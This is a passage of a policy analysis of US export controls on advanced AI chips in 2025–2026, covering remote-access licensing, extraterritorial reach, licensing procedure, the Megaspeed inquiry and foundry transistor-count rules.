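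Data centres that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Filing an application by then is not enough. The provision refers to a "significant" volume of computing without defining the word, although according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting when the period ends.

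Since 19 November, a separate provision has required sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of chips or access to parties barred from having them. By Legal 500's count, the provision raises the number of countries for which such shipments need a licence from about 40 to about 45. The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting other officials.

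Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under the country provision if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* (2026) expect the hyperscalers to benefit and non-American cloud operators to be hit hardest. The five countries hold between 7 and 9 per cent of the world's operating data centre capacity. About 30 per cent of the power contracted by Malaysian data centres is linked to companies with American headquarters.

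### A chip from Taiwan in a Malaysian data centre

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip exactly as fast as an H100, and TSMC makes 1,000 of them in Taiwan. A Malaysian company buys them and rents 800 to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is headquartered in Shanghai.

The chip is not of US origin, and if it contains no controlled American parts, the 25 per cent test does not apply either. It is still subject to the EAR because TSMC used American machines to make it and the foreign direct product rule for chips this fast applies worldwide. A second article in National Law Review (2026) confirms that the chip remains subject to the EAR after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

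The shipment needs a licence under the country provision, because the buyer is Malaysian, and under section 744.24, because its 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12,665,600. BIS would also require one under section 744.23, which it interprets as applying when a company from a listed country uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, because the data centre's customer uses 80 per cent.

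Small changes to the facts give different results. In the table, the Shanghai-owned firm is the only customer from a listed country.

| Arrangement | Country provision | Section 744.24 | Section 744.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, 800 of 1,000 chips rented to the firm | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian operator, 700 of 1,000 chips | Licence | None | Licence |
| Malaysian operator, 400 of 1,000 chips | Licence | None | None |
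| American operator in Malaysia, 800 of 2,000 chips | None, with monthly reports | Licence | None |
| French operator in France, 800 of 2,000 chips | None | Licence | None |

If the Malaysian company began with local customers and took on the Shanghai-owned firm two years later, it would still need permission. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever holds the chips must get the permission, even a company that had no part in the original sale.

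The only American companies in this chain make some of TSMC's machines. The Malaysian company can still physically switch a customer's access on or off, but BIS can now decide whether the company may serve this customer. This moves gatekeeping power from a private firm in Malaysia to a US government agency.

According to National Law Review, section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese firm that lost computing capacity in Malaysia might therefore rent it in Virginia instead, if an American provider accepted the firm as a customer and no other rule prevented it.

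### Whether the United States has the authority

The US law firm WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreigners provide as well as the export of a product. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

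BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". It treats a change of customer as a transfer of the chip, so the rule still formally applies to products. BIS also says that providing computing to a Chinese company as the main user has required a licence since 2023, and that companies that did so without one should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable.

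The objection under international law is older. States have accepted authority over their own territory and nationals. Some, led by the United States, also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial and intended effects at home. Few dispute that a state may also act against foreign threats to its security, but there is disagreement about how far that authority extends. In the Malaysian example, the conduct takes place outside the United States, and the seller, operator and customer are all foreign. Any effect on Americans would come later and indirectly, through what a Chinese company did with its model.

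European governments disputed the reach of US export law in 1982. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so the US government had no authority over a French or British company just because it made a turbine part designed in America. Britain forbade several firms to comply, and France ordered a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser to deliver. The US government then cut some of the firms off from American goods.

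In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment to a French buyer. Sensor had refused because the equipment was going to the Soviet Union. The court considered nationality, security and effects, and found that none justified applying the American ban to a Dutch company. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

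In defence of its rules, the United States can point to the 2018 statute, which lets the president control items under US jurisdiction whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The statute helps in American courts but does not bind other states. Officials also invoke national security, and the preamble to the November rule refers to weapons development, cyber-attacks and "weaponized disinformation". A company that buys American tools or chips can also be said to accept the conditions that come with them. The United States is entitled to decide whom its own companies supply, and the most effective penalty for breaking the rules is losing that supply.

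This last argument justifies the penalty better than it justifies the rule. It is persuasive for a data centre full of Nvidia chips, because its operator chose an American product. It is weaker in the British example, because the Malaysian buyer has no dealings with the maker of the machines in TSMC's plant. The link to the US in that example is also weaker than in 1982, when many of the European firms held American licences and had signed contracts accepting US export law.

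The reaction has nevertheless been milder than in 1982. Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). A state whose new industry depends on American chips has little to gain from ordering its companies to defy American law, whatever it thinks of the legal argument. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

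### How the Netherlands and Japan aligned their rules

The Netherlands and Japan were in a better position than Malaysia because American policy could not work without their companies' cooperation. ASML and Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron sold machines that Chinese plants needed, and they would have gained the sales their American competitors lost under a unilateral American ban.

The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China in 2019, under American pressure, by not renewing an export licence. After the American rules of October 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, the generation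 before extreme ultraviolet. Neither government named China in its rules, and Dutch ministers presented the controls as a matter of their own national security.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the American tool controls of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match these restrictions. The American controls went further for some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. BIS set the minimum American share for these machines at zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to require an American licence. This rule did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. In September 2024 the Netherlands added two of these models to its list, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them.

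The December 2024 rules offered a similar bargain. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions that reward countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting controls in line with American policy. South Korea and Taiwan did not receive the exemption. A year earlier, Rhodium Group's *All In* had described the American rules as a bet that partners would move from resistance to alignment.

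An aligned government keeps the power to license its own companies and has room to differ from Washington on individual cases. Its legal position is also clearer, since a Dutch ministry's authority over a Dutch exporter is beyond dispute. But it set some of its controls where Washington wanted them, knowing that US licensing would apply otherwise. Aligned governments therefore share control over exports with the United States, and their share depends partly on using it as the United States would. The countries added in November 2026 have a similar but weaker incentive, because BIS will consider the strength of their export controls when it decides on licences.

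### Owners, users and individuals

Hardly any private individuals would rent enough computing to exceed the November rule's limit. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $37 million at the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed. The rule doesn't require anyone to read people's messages or record what they ask a chatbot. To that extent, it still fits the middle path between unregulated AI and mass surveillance.

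Applying an ownership test, however, requires information about people, because companies have shareholders and "persons" in US export law include individuals. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as covering customers that individuals in the listed countries own or control. On that reading, an operator would have to find out who owns or controls a customer through its holding companies and where those people are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the operator must add together the computing it supplies to separate restricted customers. If it must, a hundred Chinese-owned start-ups renting eight H100s each would together exceed the threshold, and a careful operator would have to check the ownership of every business it serves, not only its largest customers.

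The duties concerning the customer's customer, and the exception for recommender systems, go further because they depend on what a computation is for and who benefits. An operator therefore has to ask for information that it previously had no reason to collect. The chip seller must gather the data centre's customer checks and be able to show them to BIS, which gives chip sales some of the intelligence value that Farrell and Newman found in bank messages. The information is commercial and covers far fewer people than Bostrom's neck tags would, but private companies pass it to a foreign government.

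The ownership test is also a poor guide to how a company behaves. Because the rule is designed to hold back particular countries, it restricts a Chinese-owned hospital software firm that rents enough chips, but not a reckless developer with an American or European parent.

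## How licences are granted, traded and delayed

When US export law requires a licence for a chip sale, officials in Washington decide whether the buyer gets its chips. They can weigh trade talks, foreign investment and the needs of American customers as well as the risk to national security. Courts review very little of what these officials decide.

### From application to decision

The exporter applies through SNAP-R, an online filing system. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS treats that as agreement. If the departments disagree, Executive Order 12981 of 1995 lets any of them escalate the case.

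| Level | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | Alone, after hearing the other departments |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote |
| President | The president | Alone |

The order allows 90 days for the whole process, although the clock stops in some cases, such as while the applicant answers questions. Commerce has the most influence at the lowest level, where its official can make a decision even if the other three departments disagree. To reverse that decision, a department has to persuade its own senior officials to spend time on a single sale.

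The regulations also set the policy for reviewing licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant has an unusually strong case. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason not to. Case-by-case review has no default. None of these policies gives an exporter a right to a licence, so BIS can refuse an application that meets every published condition. BIS can also make a chip much easier or harder to buy by changing the review policy, without changing the list of chips that need a licence.

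The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders, including competitors, usually can't find out who received a licence or on what terms.

### What courts can review

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and, if someone sues, show a court that they had good reasons. The 2018 statute exempts BIS from that act's provisions on public comment and judicial review. BIS relied on the exemption in January 2026, when it published a new policy on chip sales to China that took effect the same day.

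A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or did something that the statute clearly forbids. Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, made the second argument. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing while the case continued, because the company was unlikely to meet such a demanding standard. A legal challenge based on WilmerHale's doubts about whether the 2018 statute covers remote access to chips would have to meet the same standard.

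An exporter can appeal against a refused licence to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, and a company on the Entity List can petition the committee that manages the list to reconsider. Arrow China Electronics came off the list in November 2025 after the committee reviewed additional information, according to *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (Rhee, 2025), an article from the law firm that represented Arrow.

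These remedies all help companies that BIS has treated too harshly. A company that receives a licence too easily has no reason to complain, and its competitors would struggle to convince a court that they have a right to sue. Challenging lenient decisions is therefore mostly left to Congress, the press and other departments.

### The H200 rule and the 25 per cent payment

Nvidia's H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, 15,832, but its memory is larger and faster. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS expected about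 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. It must describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. It must also confirm that no military user will receive the chips or access them over a network. If the buyer rents out computing, it needs BIS's permission before passing the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

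Before export, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

The rule also caps the total computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered 1 million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China. Each product has its own cap, which rises with sales to American customers. The rule therefore keeps China's purchases of a given chip below those of the United States, but it does not set a fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy.

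The new policy covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Beijing company may therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore, even though American inspectors would have better access in Singapore.

Requiring the chips to leave from the United States also lets the US government charge for them. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so they could otherwise go straight to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would receive 25 per cent. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that included the H200, exempting many chips that would stay in the country. H200s bound for China have to enter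 the United States for testing, and the tariff applies when they arrive. The licensing rule doesn't mention a payment. Nvidia and AMD had already agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China.

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees that write tax law, call the 25 per cent payment an unconstitutional export tax. The Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The government can reply that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. But the chips enter the country only because the licensing rule requires it, and because of the exemptions, the tax falls mainly on chips that are then exported.

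The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) that the government could not collect a harbour charge on exports, because the charge depended on the cargo's value rather than on the use of the harbour. A charge of a quarter of a chip's value is similarly unrelated to the cost of reviewing a licence, and the 2018 statute forbids fees for processing applications. But Nvidia, which pays the charge and is best placed to sue, probably has more to gain from the licences than from a refund.

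The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, and it does not reduce any help an H200 would give the Chinese military. Supporters can argue that the charge leaves Nvidia with less profit from China, and that sales under conditions are better than smuggling. That defence depends on BIS enforcing the conditions. For most of them, BIS relies on certifications from the seller, who relies on information from the Chinese buyer.

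Nvidia had lobbied for this outcome. Observer, an American news site, credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with helping to reverse the Trump administration's 2025 ban on chip sales to China and regain access by that December. Customers with headquarters in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. Huang told Congress in December 2026 that he opposed strict export controls but thought some sales should remain off limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

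### Terms for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates negotiated access to chips directly with the White House. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed a quota on the country, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Days later, in May 2025, the president visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a data centre campus with up to 5 gigawatts of power. Under the terms reported at the time, the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

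In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Counted as single B300s, each allowance is about 157 times the number of chips at which a data centre serving Chinese-owned customers would now need a licence.

There is a security argument for the deal. G42 once relied on Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and agreed to remove their equipment as American pressure grew and Microsoft prepared to invest in the company. Washington could offer chip licences in return. The investment pledge is harder to justify on security grounds, since money spent on data centres in Texas doesn't make diversion of chips from Abu Dhabi less likely, and a poorer country with equally good security could pledge less.

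There is also a possible conflict of interest. MGX, an investment fund with the same chairman as G42, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company. This became public two weeks before the campus announcement. The White House has denied any connection, and the timing alone does not establish one.

### A blacklist without additions

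Delays in licensing hurt the buyer, but delays in adding a company to the Entity List help that company, because it can keep buying many products without a licence until BIS lists it. The End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listing takes effect only once BIS issues it as a rule.

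BIS made no additions for 410 days, from 9 October 2025, the date Senator Elizabeth Warren gives, to 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that in 2025 the committee approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. BIS did not publish these additions. A third source said officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities, but had not listed them.

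According to the same report, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. This account of his motive comes from unnamed sources. BIS did not explain the gap and said it uses many enforcement tools every day. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the gap the longest in more than a decade and thought it was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

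The suspension of the "affiliates rule" is clearer evidence that trade talks affected the list. The rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50 per cent owned by them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the administration would suspend it, and BIS did so for a year from 10 November 2025. Without the rule, as Rhee explains, the restrictions apply only to companies that BIS has named and to their branches. A separately incorporated subsidiary can keep buying until BIS names it too.

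The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027, again without asking for comments (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On the day BIS published the notice, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would suspend its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks.

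China has therefore gained some influence over how the United States uses its export controls. Bargaining with these restrictions can be sensible policy, especially when the other side controls materials that American companies need. But BIS presents the Entity List as a judgement about which companies threaten national security, and progress in tariff negotiations does not make a company less dangerous.

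### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company had recently received billions of dollars' worth of American chips and asked him to investigate, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Megablacklisted* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice Departments described part of the history. Other parts come from unnamed officials.

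| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents and Singapore police inspect the company | Joint statement |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
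| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer contacts the Commerce investigators | Unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its own work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| 13 November 2026 | Bessent says that other departments wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List | Public remarks |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies | Official notice |

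Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) describes the August 2025 episode in more detail, drawing on the New York Times. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly wrote that Kessler had given the company permission to approach the investigators. The investigators declined to meet and forwarded the emails to their superiors. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If this account is accurate, Nvidia had access to the head of BIS, but his staff resisted the approach and he did not overrule them.

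The long delay before the listing is harder to explain. Bessent said Treasury, Defense and State had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months but "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Those three departments would have a majority on a committee of five. It isn't publicly known whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November 2026, but the unpublished approvals of DeepSeek and CXMT suggest that a vote might not have been enough.

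Commerce and Justice did not address the delay in their statement, which credited Lutnick and Attorney General Todd Blanche and noted that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, found the explanation inadequate. He said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list, and asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two of its affiliates, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to the conservative site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). BIS had to name both affiliates separately when it listed Megaspeed because the affiliates rule was suspended.

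McGuire also thought the listing itself was too weak. BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the controls on a listed company to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the omission makes no difference for the most advanced chips, because the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers them. Even for those chips, the listing added a presumption that BIS will refuse Megaspeed's licence applications. The November 2026 rule on remote access had introduced the licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia four days earlier.

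### Changes at the top of Nvidia

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about her. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replaced him temporarily. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then urged Nvidia's board to take him back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS listed Megaspeed.

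Huang told two House committees on 1 December that Nvidia had complied with export law and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The committee leaders counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". At a Senate hearing two days later, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reports that, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the House committees, Huang testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about the matter.

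The Senate Banking Committee threatened to subpoena Lutnick after he withdrew from a hearing, and the White House said he would attend a rescheduled one. He is also due to give an interview to congressional investigators on 17 December. As of 4 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

### How strong the case for capture is

Regulators are "captured" when they serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Part of the evidence for capture here is financial. Before Lutnick joined the government, he ran the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, which held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock at the time, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A bank can hold shares for trading or for clients, so this does not measure his personal stake. His sons now run the firm, and the New York Times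 reported that one of the firm's clients will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to supply a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. These ties give Lutnick a possible motive for leniency, but no published document shows that he acted on it.

BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after its agents inspected the company, but only ten days after Bessent criticised Commerce in public. Such a quick response makes it unlikely that a lengthy procedure had been holding up the listing. Trump said of Lutnick on 16 November that "He might have delayed it".

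But the delay also has possible explanations that don't involve Nvidia. BIS had stopped adding any companies to the list, even CXMT, a memory maker whose listing would not obviously have hurt Nvidia. A general wish to avoid angering Beijing would explain both the delay and the wider halt. Prosecutors also often ask other agencies to hold back so that a suspect does not learn too much. If the reported request to pause came from the Justice Department, Commerce may have held back partly to cooperate.

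Diplomacy explains the freeze better than it explains Trump's role in Huang's return. Trump pressed Nvidia to choose Huang as chief executive while his administration was investigating one of its customers, which made it harder for officials below him to treat the company like any other. Nvidia also depends on his administration for permission to sell in China. Nvidia and the government therefore each have influence over the other, and a government that can grant or withhold licences has some say over how a chipmaker is run.

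Other institutions did respond. Journalists reported the suspicions about Megaspeed, Bessent contradicted Lutnick in public, and both parties in Congress summoned witnesses. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, so Commerce lost some control over policy during the affair. But Bessent himself had announced the suspension of the affiliates rule a year earlier, which suggests that the departments disagreed about when to trade security controls for diplomatic gains, not whether to.

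Much of the scrutiny also followed a scandal about a famous executive. Most of the companies that the committee reportedly approved in 2025 are obscure, and no comparable attention has forced BIS to publish their listings. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a bill that would have required a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days but set no deadline for decisions on other companies. The chairmen of the two House committees want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of 2026.

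## What chipmakers and foundries are able to decide

Companies make most decisions about who gets advanced chips without involving government officials. Nvidia chooses which orders to fill first, and TSMC chooses whose designs to manufacture. They had this commercial power before the export rules existed. Since January 2025, the US government has also given foundries and packaging companies a formal role in enforcing the rules, and their statements about a chip can determine whether it needs a licence.

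### Allocation, price and finance

When demand for AI chips outran supply in 2023, Nvidia had to ration them. Jensen Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. This criterion is sensible, but Nvidia applies it privately. Later that year Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips. Musk also had some control over which of his companies got chips first. CNBC reported in June 2024, from internal Nvidia emails, that he had diverted 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to his social network X.

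Scarcity also lets Nvidia charge high prices. In the year to January 2025 its gross margin was about 75 per cent, so customers paid roughly four dollars for every dollar of production cost, not counting research and other overheads. The company also uses its size to secure supply. By late October 2025 it had committed about $50 billion to inventory and manufacturing capacity, much of it at the foundries and memory makers that its competitors rely on too.

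Nvidia also finances its customers. In September 2025 it agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud provider in which it owns shares, cannot sell before April 2032. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. This helps CoreWeave borrow money to buy more Nvidia chips, because lenders know that Nvidia will pay for unsold capacity. In November 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had guaranteed another partner's lease for up to $860 million. It also agreed that month to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia.

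These deals let Nvidia influence which cloud companies can grow, and it has a reason to favour those that do not design their own chips. Its investments in AI developers have not made them exclusive customers, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed large contracts for other companies' chips.

Competition authorities have investigated some of this conduct. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. The US Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia in 2024, reportedly to examine whether the company penalised buyers who also used competitors' chips. Nvidia says it wins on merit. China's regulator opened an inquiry in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025. By early 2026, none of the three investigations had led to a fine or a court judgment.

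The Chinese case concerns conditions that Nvidia accepted when it bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020, including a promise to keep supplying China on fair terms. The regulator did not say how Nvidia broke them. If the breach was a failure to supply chips that Washington forbade Nvidia to sell, the company faces a penalty in China for obeying US law.

### How a foundry must treat a chip design

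The rules for foundries address the risk that a customer will lie about what its chip can do. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC stopped supplying the company. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order reportedly matched the component.

BIS (2025) explains why a foundry might miss such a deception. Contracts can bar it from analysing a customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer can also order a modest chip and have another company combine several copies in one package. BIS therefore chose two criteria that manufacturers can check themselves: the production process and the number of transistors.

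When a foundry or packager wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that are not flat, it must now presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. This covers many ordinary chips, including recent phone processors. The rule of January 2025 offered three ways to rebut the presumption:

- The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
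- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. To estimate the number, the manufacturer multiplies the area of each die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit) by the density that the process can achieve, then adds up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion:

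100 million × 250 = 25 billion

One such die passes. Two in the same package count as 50 billion and fail, which is why BIS cares who does the packaging.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and put on a public list. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla. All but seven were American, counting BAE Systems' American subsidiary as American. The list of approved packagers had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

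Authorized status is a temporary substitute, open to designers with headquarters in Taiwan or a country in A:1 or A:5, two groups that Washington trusts, and no parent company in a restricted country. The designer fills in a vetting form, and the foundry has to investigate any worrying answer, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. Every quarter the foundry reports to BIS what it has sold to each authorized designer, including product names and quantities. BIS gave foundries this duty because so few of them can make advanced chips. Samsung and Intel also design chips, so a designer may have to give its ownership details to a competitor.

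Authorized IC designer status was due to become harder to keep in April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer is authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after it applies. A company that applies on the last day of 2026 would lose the status on 29 June 2027 if officials had not decided by then.

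### The November 2026 tightening

According to National Law Review, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent advanced chips could still design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. A shell company in a third country could place the order. The November 2026 rule therefore removes both transistor-count attestations for designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, listed countries. These include China, the other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the five countries that the same rule newly restricts, including Malaysia. The rule also requires a licence for any controlled data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chip is going.

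| Designer | Approved status | Authorized status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch start-up | Can apply | Yes, but from 2027 only for 180 days after applying | Accepted |
| Malaysian start-up | Can apply | Not available | Not accepted |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Not available | Not available | Not accepted |

Suppose the Malaysian start-up has designed a factory-camera chip with 5 billion transistors, a sixth of the limit, and wants TSMC to make and package it on a 12-nanometre process. Before 19 November 2026, TSMC could have attested to the transistor count and shipped the chips without a licence. It can no longer ship them on that basis, even if every camera is for a factory in Germany.

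The start-up can now apply for approval. It must submit information on its identity and ownership, describe how it keeps records, and certify that it will comply with the rules. It must then report any material change, and BIS can later suspend or revoke the approval. The End-User Review Committee, which also manages the Entity List, decides the application. The committee considers the company's compliance record, whether to inspect the site first, its relationships with other companies and the strength of Malaysia's export controls. The procedure comes from an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers that requires a unanimous vote for approval, so any department on the committee can block an application.

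Alternatively, TSMC can apply for a licence to ship the chips, and BIS can refuse. TSMC can also decline the work at the outset, since nothing obliges it to take a small order that comes with extra paperwork. The start-up therefore needs the agreement of both a foundry and officials in Washington, although its product is not an AI chip in any ordinary sense.

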